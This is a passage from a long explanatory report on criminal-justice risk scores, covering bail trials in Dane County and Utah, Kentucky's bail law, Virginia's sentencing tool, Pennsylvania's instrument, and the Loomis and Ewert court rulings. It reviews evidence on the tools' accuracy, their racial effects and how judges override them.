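The existing instrument looks accurate only because it predicts that hardly anyone will return to prison. A rule that predicted no returns would have been right 71% of the time. Compared with the new model, the lowest-score policy would produce about 108 fewer false positives and 41 more false negatives per 1,000 people. A higher threshold would shift errors in the same direction, so the pool of models may not be the only reason for the drop in false positives. The training data also contained a much larger share of people who returned to prison than the 2019 group did, which probably made the new models predict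 returns too often.

The search for smaller disparities had less effect on new cases than on the training data. In the training data, the largest gap in false positive rates was 30 percentage points for the accurate model and 14 for the lowest-score policy. Among people released in 2019, the accurate model's gap was 2.5 points before any search. Some groups were also very small. Women made up under 4% of all releases, which would mean about 70 women in the 2019 test. The study shows that a jurisdiction can look for a less unequal model with little loss of accuracy, but an American court would have to repeat the search with its own data and test the result on later cases.

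### When a high score brings help

Most of these arguments assume that a high score hurts the person who receives it. If a high score leads to drug treatment or help with housing, a false positive gives someone a service they may not have needed, while a false negative leaves out someone who might have benefited. The same COMPAS errors would then favor different people, because white defendants who were rearrested were more likely than Black ones to have low scores and so would more often miss out on help.

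The best threshold also depends on the intervention. Detention does great harm, so c is high and a court should detain only people who pose a very high risk. A text message reminding someone of a court date costs almost nothing, so c is close to zero and the court can send one to everybody, without a score to decide who gets a reminder or a fairness measure to check the decision.

Expensive services are harder to allocate, because the riskiest people are not always the ones who would benefit most. Someone who misses court because they can't afford the bus may gain more from a free ride than someone at higher risk who is avoiding the police. A score that predicts missed court dates doesn't show which of them would benefit more. To allocate rides well, a court would need evidence on how much rides reduce missed dates for different kinds of people.

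Many programs, including federal probation, combine help with control. RisCanvi is used in decisions on both parole and rehabilitation. Giving a prisoner the lowest score from 78 models could improve their chance of parole but reduce their chance of a place in a treatment program. A prison could avoid that conflict by using the lower score for parole and the higher one for treatment when the models disagree, as long as the treatment is voluntary and the higher score stays out of the parole file.

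## Measuring what scores change in bail decisions

A risk score can meet whichever standard of equal treatment a court prefers and still widen the gap between two groups' bail outcomes, because judges make the decisions. They may ignore the score, or follow it more readily for some defendants than for others.

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same moderate score, and a judge without the tool would release 50 from each group. With the tool, the judge sees a recommendation to release all 200. If the judge follows it for 40 of the remaining 50 white defendants but only 20 of the remaining 50 Black defendants, the release rates become 90% and 70%. Both rates rise, but a 20-point gap opens between people with the same score. Conversely, a badly biased score does no harm if nobody in the court acts on it.

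Researchers have to compare decisions made with and without a tool to find its effect on groups. Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, call this comparison essential because a racial gap may exist before a court adopts a tool.

### Three ways to compare

The easiest design compares a court before and after it adopts a tool. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) studied the effects of the PSA in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted it in June 2014. The study covered more than 60,000 people's cases, according to *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*, an account by Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder. Judges used money bail less and released more people on a promise to return, with no rise in missed court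 dates or new crime. But the county had also trained its magistrates and judges in the standards for release and detention, so nobody can say how much of the result came from the scores.

A second design subtracts the change among cases that the new policy did not affect:

effect = (rate after − rate before, with the tool) − (rate after − rate before, without it)

If the release rate rises from 40% to 55% in a county that adopts a tool, and from 42% to 50% in a neighboring county that does not, the tool's estimated effect is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. Subtracting the neighboring county's change removes the effect of anything that changed in both counties, such as a fall in crime. The estimate is wrong if the two counties' release rates would have changed by different amounts without the tool.

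Random assignment deals with that problem. The court shows the judge the score in a randomly chosen half of cases, so the two halves otherwise differ only by chance. But a judge who sees scores in half the cases may learn from them and decide the other half differently, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from the Dane County trial to simulate how judges' habits, and the way researchers allocate cases among judges, could shift the estimated effect on decisions.

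Effects on racial gaps are also harder to detect than overall effects of the same size. A trial with equal numbers of Black and white defendants needs about four times as many cases to detect a 5-point difference between the effects on the two groups as to detect a 5-point overall effect.

### Kentucky's mandatory scores

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the scores and recommended that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could still overrule the recommendation.

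The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and by more among people at low or moderate risk. Judges then gradually returned to their earlier practices, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

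Release itself rose much less than release without bail, probably in part because some defendants whom judges excused from paying bail would have paid it and been released anyway. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the increase in release among low- and moderate-risk defendants at 4 percentage points. It would have been 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends in different regions. This adjustment matters a lot in a state where Black and white defendants tend to live in different places. Suppose 80% of white defendants appear in rural courts and 80% of Black defendants in city courts. If the law leads rural judges to release 20 more of every 100 defendants without bail, and city judges to release 5 more, the rate of release without bail rises by 17 points for white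 defendants (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5) and by 8 points for Black defendants, even though no judge treats the two groups differently.

The economist Alex Albright found a similar pattern in a 2019 paper on the same law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Judges in counties with larger white populations changed their decisions more. Geography did not explain everything, because judges also departed from a lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. This finding alone does not prove that judges discriminated, since defendants with equal scores may differ in ways a judge can legitimately consider, such as the seriousness of the charge.

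Kentucky's experience helps separate the effect of risk scores from that of bail recommendations, because most judges already had the scores before June 2011, when low- and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation for lenient bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these cases with high-risk cases, which did not gain that recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, a proportional increase equivalent to a move from 20% to 30%.

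Some of the increase in lenient bail could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to look. Albright estimated that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges would learn nothing new from these people's scores, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

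Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame from the judge to whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation but do not rule out others, such as judges deferring to what the legislature wanted. Either way, a state that wants fewer people to face money bail might get much of the benefit from recommending release in minor cases, without scoring anyone.

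### The Dane County trial

The first randomized trial of a risk tool in actual bail decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 2017, partly out of concern about racial disparities, the county's justice council decided to introduce the PSA with a local framework that turned the scores into a recommendation. It asked the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School to test the combination.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a commissioner (the judicial officer who holds first hearings), the prosecutor and the defense lawyer all had the PSA report in a randomly selected half of hearings, and nobody had it in the other half. The researchers then followed the cases for two years. They hoped the report would reduce crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities.

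Danser and colleagues found that the report moved bail decisions for people with a rearrest score of 5 out of 6 modestly toward its recommendations.

| Decision | Report available | Report not available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (no payment) | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. For these defendants, the report made commissioners stricter, mostly by leading them to set small amounts of bail instead of signature bonds.

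New criminal activity before the case ended occurred in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it. Danser and colleagues found no statistically significant change in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or any measure of racial fairness. They concluded that the tool had neither produced the hoped-for improvements nor caused harm.

They offer two explanations and call both best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Selective labels could account for some of this, since the high scorers who got out may have been safer than those who stayed in jail.

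The second explanation is that the type of bail had little effect on how people behaved. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of arrested people would miss court or offend if given a signature bond but not if given low cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either.

If that estimate is right, the trial had almost no chance of detecting an effect on crime. For every 100 people with a score of 5, the report moved 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 were deterrable, the switch would prevent 0.65 arrests per 100 people. An early analysis of the trial used 1,891 cases, few enough that chance alone could move the difference in new criminal activity by about 4 percentage points in either direction. The full trial ran longer and would be more precise, but not enough to detect an effect that small.

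The same caution applies to race. The trial's finding of no significant change in fairness does not rule out a small improvement or deterioration. A county that adopted the tool to reduce an existing disparity also gets no evidence from this finding that the tool does so.

### The sister trial in Utah

The Access to Justice Lab ran similar trials elsewhere. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) reports figures from four Utah counties, covering 9,855 people's first arrests during the study. Utah judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a short sworn statement by the arresting officer and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a randomly chosen group of defendants, they also saw the PSA report.

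The next table compares Utah with the early Dane County data that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* "Release" means release without cash bail. Each column adds up to all cases in that group.

| Judge's decision and recommendation | Dane, no report | Dane, report | Utah, no report | Utah, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
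| Neither release | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Judge releases, recommendation does not | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge does not release, recommendation does | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

The tool's recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions in Dane County but far more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah, where judges refused release without bail to about half of all defendants even though the tool recommended it.

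The report's effects differed between Dane County and Utah. In the early Dane County data, the share of people released without bail stayed at about 75%, so the report changed who paid bail without changing how many people did. In Utah, that share rose from 18% to 24%, an increase too large to attribute to chance, but judges who had the report still released only 28% of the people it recommended for release.

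Utah judges released more people when they had the report, with no clear rise in rearrest. The paper gives two-year rearrest rates for each combination in the table. Their weighted averages are about 16% without the report and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result resembles the one from Mecklenburg County, but the Utah study has a stronger design. It excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read, a group that may include some of the more serious cases.

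Imai and colleagues use the trial to criticize risk scores more broadly. A score estimates what a person would do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. The researchers sort defendants into four types.

| | Rearrested if released without bail | Rearrested if given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
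| Likely to be rearrested either way | Yes | Yes |

A perfect risk score would give the second and fourth types the same high number. But bail prevents a crime only in the second type, and in the third it causes one, perhaps because someone loses a job while in jail. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would take account of the outcome under each decision, though they have not built one for courts to use. Nobody can observe which type a given person is, since each person gets only one decision. The estimates depend on the researchers having recorded everything that affected both the judge's decision and the outcome. This assumption is unusually believable in Utah, where the researchers had the same files as the judges.

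### Would the tool decide better alone?

If judges often disregard a recommendation, it matters whether they are right to do so. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared three ways of deciding in Dane County: the judge alone, the judge with the report, and the recommendation alone. They counted two kinds of wrong decision. A "wrong release" was a signature bond for a person who then had the bad outcome, and a "needless bail" was cash bail for a person who would have had no bad outcome on a signature bond.

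Researchers cannot count needless bails directly, because nobody sees what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But if cases are randomly assigned to judges with or without the report, researchers can estimate how the report changes the number of needless bails without knowing the total. For example, if each half of a trial has 1,000 cases, judges might grant 750 signature bonds in each. Without the report, 200 of those people are rearrested and 550 are not. With it, 190 are rearrested and 560 are not, so wrong releases fall by 10. Because cases were assigned at random, both halves contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 10 more of them received one with the report, about 10 fewer must have received a needless bail. Total errors therefore fall by about 20.

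In the actual data, the report left the judge's error rate unchanged. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this held across gender and race.

The recommendation alone is harder to judge because no defendant's bail depended on it alone. When the judge granted a signature bond against the recommendation (20.7% of cases without the report), the outcome is on record. When the judge set cash bail against a recommendation for a signature bond (9.4%), there is no record of what would have happened under a signature bond, so the researchers had to allow for anywhere from none to all of those defendants having the bad outcome.

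The comparison was still clear for two of the three outcomes, missed court dates and violent arrests. Following the recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the report, mostly by imposing bail needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it also did worse than the judge.

This finding is more about Dane County's recommendations than about the PSA's nine factors. The county's framework decided which scores led to cash bail, and a more lenient framework would have produced fewer unnecessary cash bail recommendations from the same scores. The error count also treats bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if bail would not have stopped them. Danser and colleagues estimate that it would not have stopped most of these people. The finding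 also does not contradict the simulated gains in New York, because those came from an algorithm that researchers built for that city, while the PSA is a short points scale designed to work anywhere.

### Judges who override

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the closest study of overrides so far, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which covered 62 judges in a court that assigned cases at random. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

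The difference in performance seems to come from what the judges noticed. Angelova and colleagues collected details from case files that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. Judges who beat the algorithm were significantly less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or be rearrested. Only about six of the 62 judges beat the algorithm, so the evidence on how they did it is suggestive at best.

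Judging by these figures, a court that forbade overrides would make better decisions on average. But it would lose its best judges' knowledge, and the same policy would have added errors in Dane County. Telling judges how their past overrides turned out seems a safer first step.

Whether judges override a score also depends on what they need it for. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, studied American pretrial hearings and found that people in court used the scores unevenly. If judges use a score to defend decisions it supports and set it aside when they disagree with it, as Albright's results would suggest, then an average effect near zero can hide substantial changes in individual cases.

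### What the reviews found

Single courts differ so much that a county thinking about a tool would like an average. Two systematic reviews have tried to provide one.

Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of the use of risk tools by courts and correctional agencies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the odds ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for recidivism. If 40% of people would otherwise have been incarcerated, an odds ratio of 0.63 lowers the share to about 30%. That reduction would be worthwhile if real, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

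Only six of the articles in the review dealt with race. In five, fewer people from minority groups were detained or imprisoned after a tool was introduced, but only two found that the gap with white people had narrowed. If detention falls from 50% to 40% for Black defendants and from 30% to 20% for white defendants, the gap stays at 20 percentage points, while the Black rate goes from 1.7 times the white rate to twice the white rate. A study should report both the difference and the ratio, because either one alone can make the tool's effect look better or worse than it was.

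Lawson and colleagues updated the work on race in 2024, finding 21 articles, all from the United States, and rating each study's quality. Sixteen concerned decisions before the verdict, such as bail. Ten articles reported that the tool neither created nor worsened a disparity, eight that it reduced one, and three that it had a disparate impact.

| Finding | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
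| No disparate impact, or a smaller disparity | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Disparate impact | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In the one strong study that found a disparate impact, white probationers with low scores received longer sentences than Black probationers with similar scores. Both articles that found harsher treatment of Black people were weak, and one of them concerns sentencing in Virginia.

The eighteen-to-three count is not decisive, because it gives a small, poor study the same weight as a large, careful one. An article that found no effect may have had too few cases to detect one. At least two of the eight favorable articles simulate what would have happened if officials had followed the tool, and the Kentucky experience shows that officials' actual decisions can be very different. Of the five strong studies in the first row, only two compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced,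 which Lawson and colleagues consider the best design for the question. Two others looked only at decisions made afterwards, so they had no baseline.

Many of the 21 articles also omitted the number of people who should have been scored but were not. If staff skip the assessment for defendants they expect the judge to detain, scoring will seem to help defendants more than it does. The safest reading is that nobody has shown that the tools generally widen or narrow racial gaps in bail decisions. Results from Kentucky suggest that the effect varies by county.

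### The argument over keeping the tools

Pretrial tools spread quickly before most of this evidence existed. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions in a 2019 survey used one, and nearly half had introduced theirs within the previous five years. Fourteen states passed laws in 2017 to introduce, develop or regulate the tools. The organization promotes one of these tools, the PSA, but other surveys also point to wide use.

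Opposition grew at the same time. In 2018, more than 100 civil rights and community organizations signed a statement against the use of pretrial risk tools. The signatories said that any tools used anyway should never recommend detention, should be designed to reduce racial disparities, and should be open to inspection and testing by outsiders. They also said that any defendant a tool did not recommend for immediate release should get a full hearing with a lawyer.

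The Pretrial Justice Institute had been among the best-known advocates of replacing money bail with risk assessment. In 2020 it reversed its position, arguing that tools built on data from a racially unequal system could not be part of a fair system.

In their review, Lawson and colleagues give the researchers' reply that courts that drop the tools return to unaided judgment, which produced large racial disparities long before courts used risk scores. They cite small reductions in detention where courts have used the tools, and a lack of consistent evidence that the tools make disparities worse. They conclude that the evidence for using the tools is more consistent than the evidence that the tools harm minority groups.

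The reply is partly fair, but it relies on studies that the same reviewers rated mostly weak or moderate, and the randomized trial in Dane County found no benefit to offset the critics' concerns. The reply also depends on the assumption that a judge's intuition is the only alternative to a score, but a legislature can restrict money bail directly. Illinois abolished it in September 2023, and its law allows courts to consult a validated risk tool but not to detain anyone based on the score alone.

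The trials give some support to the civil rights groups' first condition. In Utah, where the recommendations were more lenient than the judges, the report led to more release. In Dane County, it led to more cash bail for people with a rearrest score of 5, with no measurable gain in safety. A rule that let a tool recommend release but never detention would keep the effect seen in Utah and prevent much of the effect seen in Dane County, if it also barred recommendations for cash bail. Judges might still treat the lack of a recommendation as a warning.

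Adoption of risk assessment has been mixed since 2020. In November of that year, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment, although many of the state's counties still use such tools. More places have since adopted the PSA. A county can also drop a single score from its bail decisions, as researchers advised Pennington County to do with the PSA's failure-to-appear score.

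## Measuring what scores change at sentencing

A bail decision lasts until the case ends, but a prison sentence can last for years and may change how someone behaves afterwards. People in prison can't commit crimes outside, but they can lose their jobs or meet other offenders. The measured effect of a sentence therefore depends on when researchers start counting new crimes.

The measured effect of prison on reconviction can depend on whether the follow-up period starts at sentencing or at release. Suppose 40 of every 100 people on probation would have a new felony conviction within three years. If a judge instead sent the same people to prison for two years, 15 of every 100 might have one within three years of sentencing, since they would be free for only one of those years, but 45 might have one within three years of release. Prison would appear to reduce reconvictions in the first count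 and slightly increase them in the second, and both results can be correct.

A sentence has to reflect blame as well as risk. A judge who gives a light sentence to someone with a high risk score may have misjudged the risk, or may accept the forecast and still think the person deserves mercy. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from data on reoffending.

### Virginia's diversion tool

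In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison and jail. To choose them, the state's sentencing commission built a points-based tool from the records of 1,500 people and introduced it statewide in July 2002. The tool predicts whether a person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community.

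The instrument covers people convicted of drug offenses, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommend jail or prison. If a person scores below a cutoff, a checked box on the judge's cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment. The alternative to prison is probation or a shorter term in jail, and the alternative to jail is a sentence without custody.

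In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the tool with two comparisons. The first, from their 2019 working paper of the same name, compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who differed in little except the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced sentences, although judges diverted only 44% of the people it recommended for diversion. Prosecutors may account for some of the effect, because most felony cases end in a guilty plea and the score is available during plea talks.

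The second comparison measured the tool's net effect. It compared how outcomes changed for people the tool covered and for people it did not, over the two years before and after July 2002. The estimates below come from the 2023 appendix to Stevenson and Doleac's article, and the intervals are calculated from the appendix's standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
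|---|---|---|
| Sent to prison or jail | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 points | +0.4 to +2.7 |

The tool was meant to reduce incarceration but did not, and reoffending did not fall either. Convictions after release rose by a statistically significant amount, but new felony charges rose only about half as much, and that increase could easily be due to chance. The rise in convictions is therefore weak evidence that the tool did harm.

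Incarceration stayed level because judges became stricter with people who did not get a recommendation for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of people with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. A tool meant to recommend only leniency may therefore also lead to harsher sentences, because judges may read an unchecked box as advice to be severe.

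Shifting prison time from low scorers to high scorers should have reduced crime, unless prison made the high scorers more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of that effect near the cutoff. People just above the cutoff spent more time locked up than people just below it, and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing and 6 points less likely within seven. The result may not apply to people with much higher scores. The shift may also have failed to reduce crime because the tool ranked people only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.58. Judges also used the tool less over time. They diverted 45% to 50% of low scorers in the early years but 35% to 40% in the years up to 2017.

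A second study of Virginia, by Yi-Jen Ho, appears more favorable. It covered more than 50,000 convictions, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, and found that the recommendations made low-risk people 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These figures are compatible with no overall reduction in incarceration, because they leave out people whose scores were too high for a recommendation.

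On Virginia's separate tool for sexual offenses, a high score raises the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score leaves the range unchanged. Yet after the state introduced the tool in 2001, sentences for rape fell by about 24% on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected lenient judges from public anger, much as Albright argued that a bail recommendation shifts blame away from the judge. Several Virginia judges described this concern in interviews, but the study did not test the explanation.

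### Race in the Virginia results

White people were 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating than Black people with the same recommended sentence. The inputs that contributed most to the racial gap in scores were past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities across the state, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 12% increase in Black people's sentences relative to white people's. Judges had already been giving Black people harsher sentences, so using a tool that rated them as higher risk would not necessarily widen the gap.

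In the courts where the recommendation seemed to matter most, however, Black people's sentences became about 17% longer relative to white people's. Black people's higher scores explain part of the increase. The rest arose because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white people than with Black people who had the same scores. These courts may differ from others in ways unrelated to the tool, so heavier use might not have the same effect elsewhere.

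### Why judges and tools disagree about age

Being under 30 adds 13 points to a person's score on the Virginia tool, while five or more past incarcerations as an adult add only nine. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. They consider young adults less blameworthy because they are more impulsive and their brains are still developing.

Virginia's judges mostly kept to the tradition of leniency toward young people. Among people with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older people did. But the tool increased young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by about 12%, both relative to older people.

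Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The results depend on what counts as "alternative punishment" and on how judges treat high scorers. The table shows changes in the chance of incarceration, in percentage points.

| Simulated rule | Everyone covered | Black relative to white | Under 23 relative to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| No custody for anyone rated low risk | −19 | +3 | +12 |
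| For low scorers, 12 months in jail instead of prison and no custody instead of jail | −7 | 0 | +8 |
| No custody for low scorers, and average sentences for high scorers with the same score and guidelines | −7 | +1 | +16 |

None of the racial differences in the table is statistically significant, although under the first rule Black people's sentences would have become about 18% longer relative to white people's. The age gap grows under every rule. Under the first, people under 23 would go to prison or jail less often than before, but the drop for older people would be about twice as large. The third rule also removes judges' leniency toward young people with high scores, so it could raise the number of young people in custody. Its estimated overall reduction is probably too low, because averaging assigns some custody to people who received none from judges.

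These results complicate the claim that judges are poor at predicting crime. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old and jails a safer 40-year-old looks mistaken in a simulation that counts only reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies, including the New York bail simulation, may therefore have overestimated how much courts could gain from an algorithm. Leniency toward young defendants probably does not explain all the apparent mistakes, since Rambachan and Ludwig still found some after allowing judges' preferences to vary with the defendant's age.

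Judges can correct for the weight a risk score gives to youth only if they know about it. Giving Compass summarizes an argument by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin that the stigma of a high-risk label may influence judges even when they separately consider youth as a reason for leniency. Printing the number of points that come from age would let judges see the conflict between youth raising the score and youth being a reason for leniency.

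Age also limits how far a score can justify a long sentence. A 22-year-old who serves eight years is released at 30, when the tool would no longer add the 13 points for youth. A three-year forecast made at sentencing is weak evidence of how dangerous that person would be in the final years of the term.

### Pennsylvania's narrower instrument

A 2010 law required Pennsylvania's sentencing commission to adopt a risk instrument. The law allowed courts to use it to gauge the risk of reoffending, decide whether a case needs a fuller assessment, and find candidates for alternative sentences. *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) records that the commission took ten years and at least five published proposals to produce a version it could adopt.

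*Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) describes a very public process in which witnesses objected to the instrument on grounds of race, sex and due process. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's research list shows some of the response. Its staff studied the effects of removing age, sex and county from the formula, compared options for handling sex, examined a different cut point for high risk, and answered an outside review by Carnegie Mellon University. State Representative Todd Stephens, the commission's vice chairman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that testimony had improved the instrument, but State Senator Sharif Street, another member, still had grave concerns.

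The commission built the instrument on 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*. Courts have had to use it since July 2020, but only to identify cases in which the judge should get more information before choosing a sentence, according to the Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*. Drunk-driving cases are exempt.

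This is a much weaker role than the one in Virginia, and it addresses part of the criticism. But the judge still learns the risk category before sentencing, and The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* warns that this may affect the outcome whatever the official purpose. The extra information can also bring back facts that critics wanted to exclude. The American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania told WITF (2019) that some counties' follow-up tools include questions about a defendant's neighborhood or friends' criminal records, which it considers directly correlated with race.

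Fogliato and colleagues showed that missed arrests could explain why the instrument seemed to overestimate white people's risk, so the validation by race is inconclusive. Equal accuracy would not have answered the AI Now Institute's (2019) objection that the commission had not shown that the instrument would reduce racial disparities or the number of people in prison.

Pennsylvania law (*204 Pa. Code § 305.2*) requires the state's sentencing commission to publish an analysis of sentencing patterns and racial impact after the first year of using its risk assessment instrument. The commission still describes the instrument as in effect, but the newest research on its list is from 2019. Because the instrument has cut points, researchers could measure its effects by comparing people who score just above and just below them, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia.

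### The claims in State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court, on three grounds, that using a COMPAS score at his sentencing violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He had received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, against a maximum of 17 and a half years.

Loomis first argued that secrecy prevented him from checking whether the information behind his sentence was accurate. He relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defense never saw. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same report as the judge. It included 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests, so he could dispute any answers that were wrong. But defendants who can't see the weights can't tell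 whether the formula gives a correct answer unreasonable weight, or how much an error changed the score.

Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the outcome, but held that a judge could consider the score alongside other facts. It noted that someone who has never committed a violent offense can still score high on the violence scale if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age and have failed on supervision. Judges also generalize from other people without an algorithm, as when they expect a person with 12 arrests to offend again.

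The third claim concerned COMPAS's use of sex. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counts being male as a risk factor or only compares men with other men. The court accepted either use as a way to make the score more accurate, and held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex. Loomis did not argue that the score violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination, so the ruling leaves that question open.

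All three claims failed. Besides limiting how judges may use the scores, the court ordered that every presentence report containing them warn the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority defendants as high risk;
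- the tool uses a national comparison sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring and updating;
- its developers made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings are accurate but hard to act on. A judge who reads that studies have raised questions about race does not learn whether a particular score is too high or too low, or by how much. The court did expect the warnings to change as evidence arrived, for example after someone tested COMPAS in Wisconsin.

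The court also required judges to explain which other factors independently support a sentence. This is a weak safeguard, because a judge can nearly always name some. Loomis's judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Nobody can check such a statement in a single case, but comparing many similar cases, as in Virginia, can reveal the score's influence.

Later American courts have mostly followed Wisconsin's approach. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and in 2019 Iowa's highest court ruled in *State v. Headley* that sentencing judges may consider risk assessments. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix lists 27 states that use risk assessments in some form at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits them.

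### Canada's Ewert decision

The Supreme Court of Canada took a stricter view of unvalidated tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a long prison term, challenged tools that the federal prison service used to measure psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, arguing that no research had shown they worked for Indigenous people.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada found that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the law. A statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate, and the court held that this information includes test results. The service had known for years of concerns that its tests might be culturally biased and had not acted on them. According to Law Times, the court also relied on a provision of the same statute that acknowledges systemic discrimination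 against Indigenous prisoners. The court did not find a breach of Ewert's constitutional rights, rdnewsNOW reported.

The Wisconsin court left judges to allow for a similar gap in the evidence, while the Canadian court made the agency responsible for closing it. The cases are not direct opposites, because *Ewert* concerned decisions inside prison, such as what support to give someone, and depended on a statutory duty that had no equivalent in *Loomis*. The Canadian court found only that the agency had failed to find out whether its tools were biased, not that they were. In Pennington County, the PSA's failure-to-appear score was no better than guessing for Native American defendants, which illustrates why a test on the general population is not enough.

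### Group traits and deserved punishment

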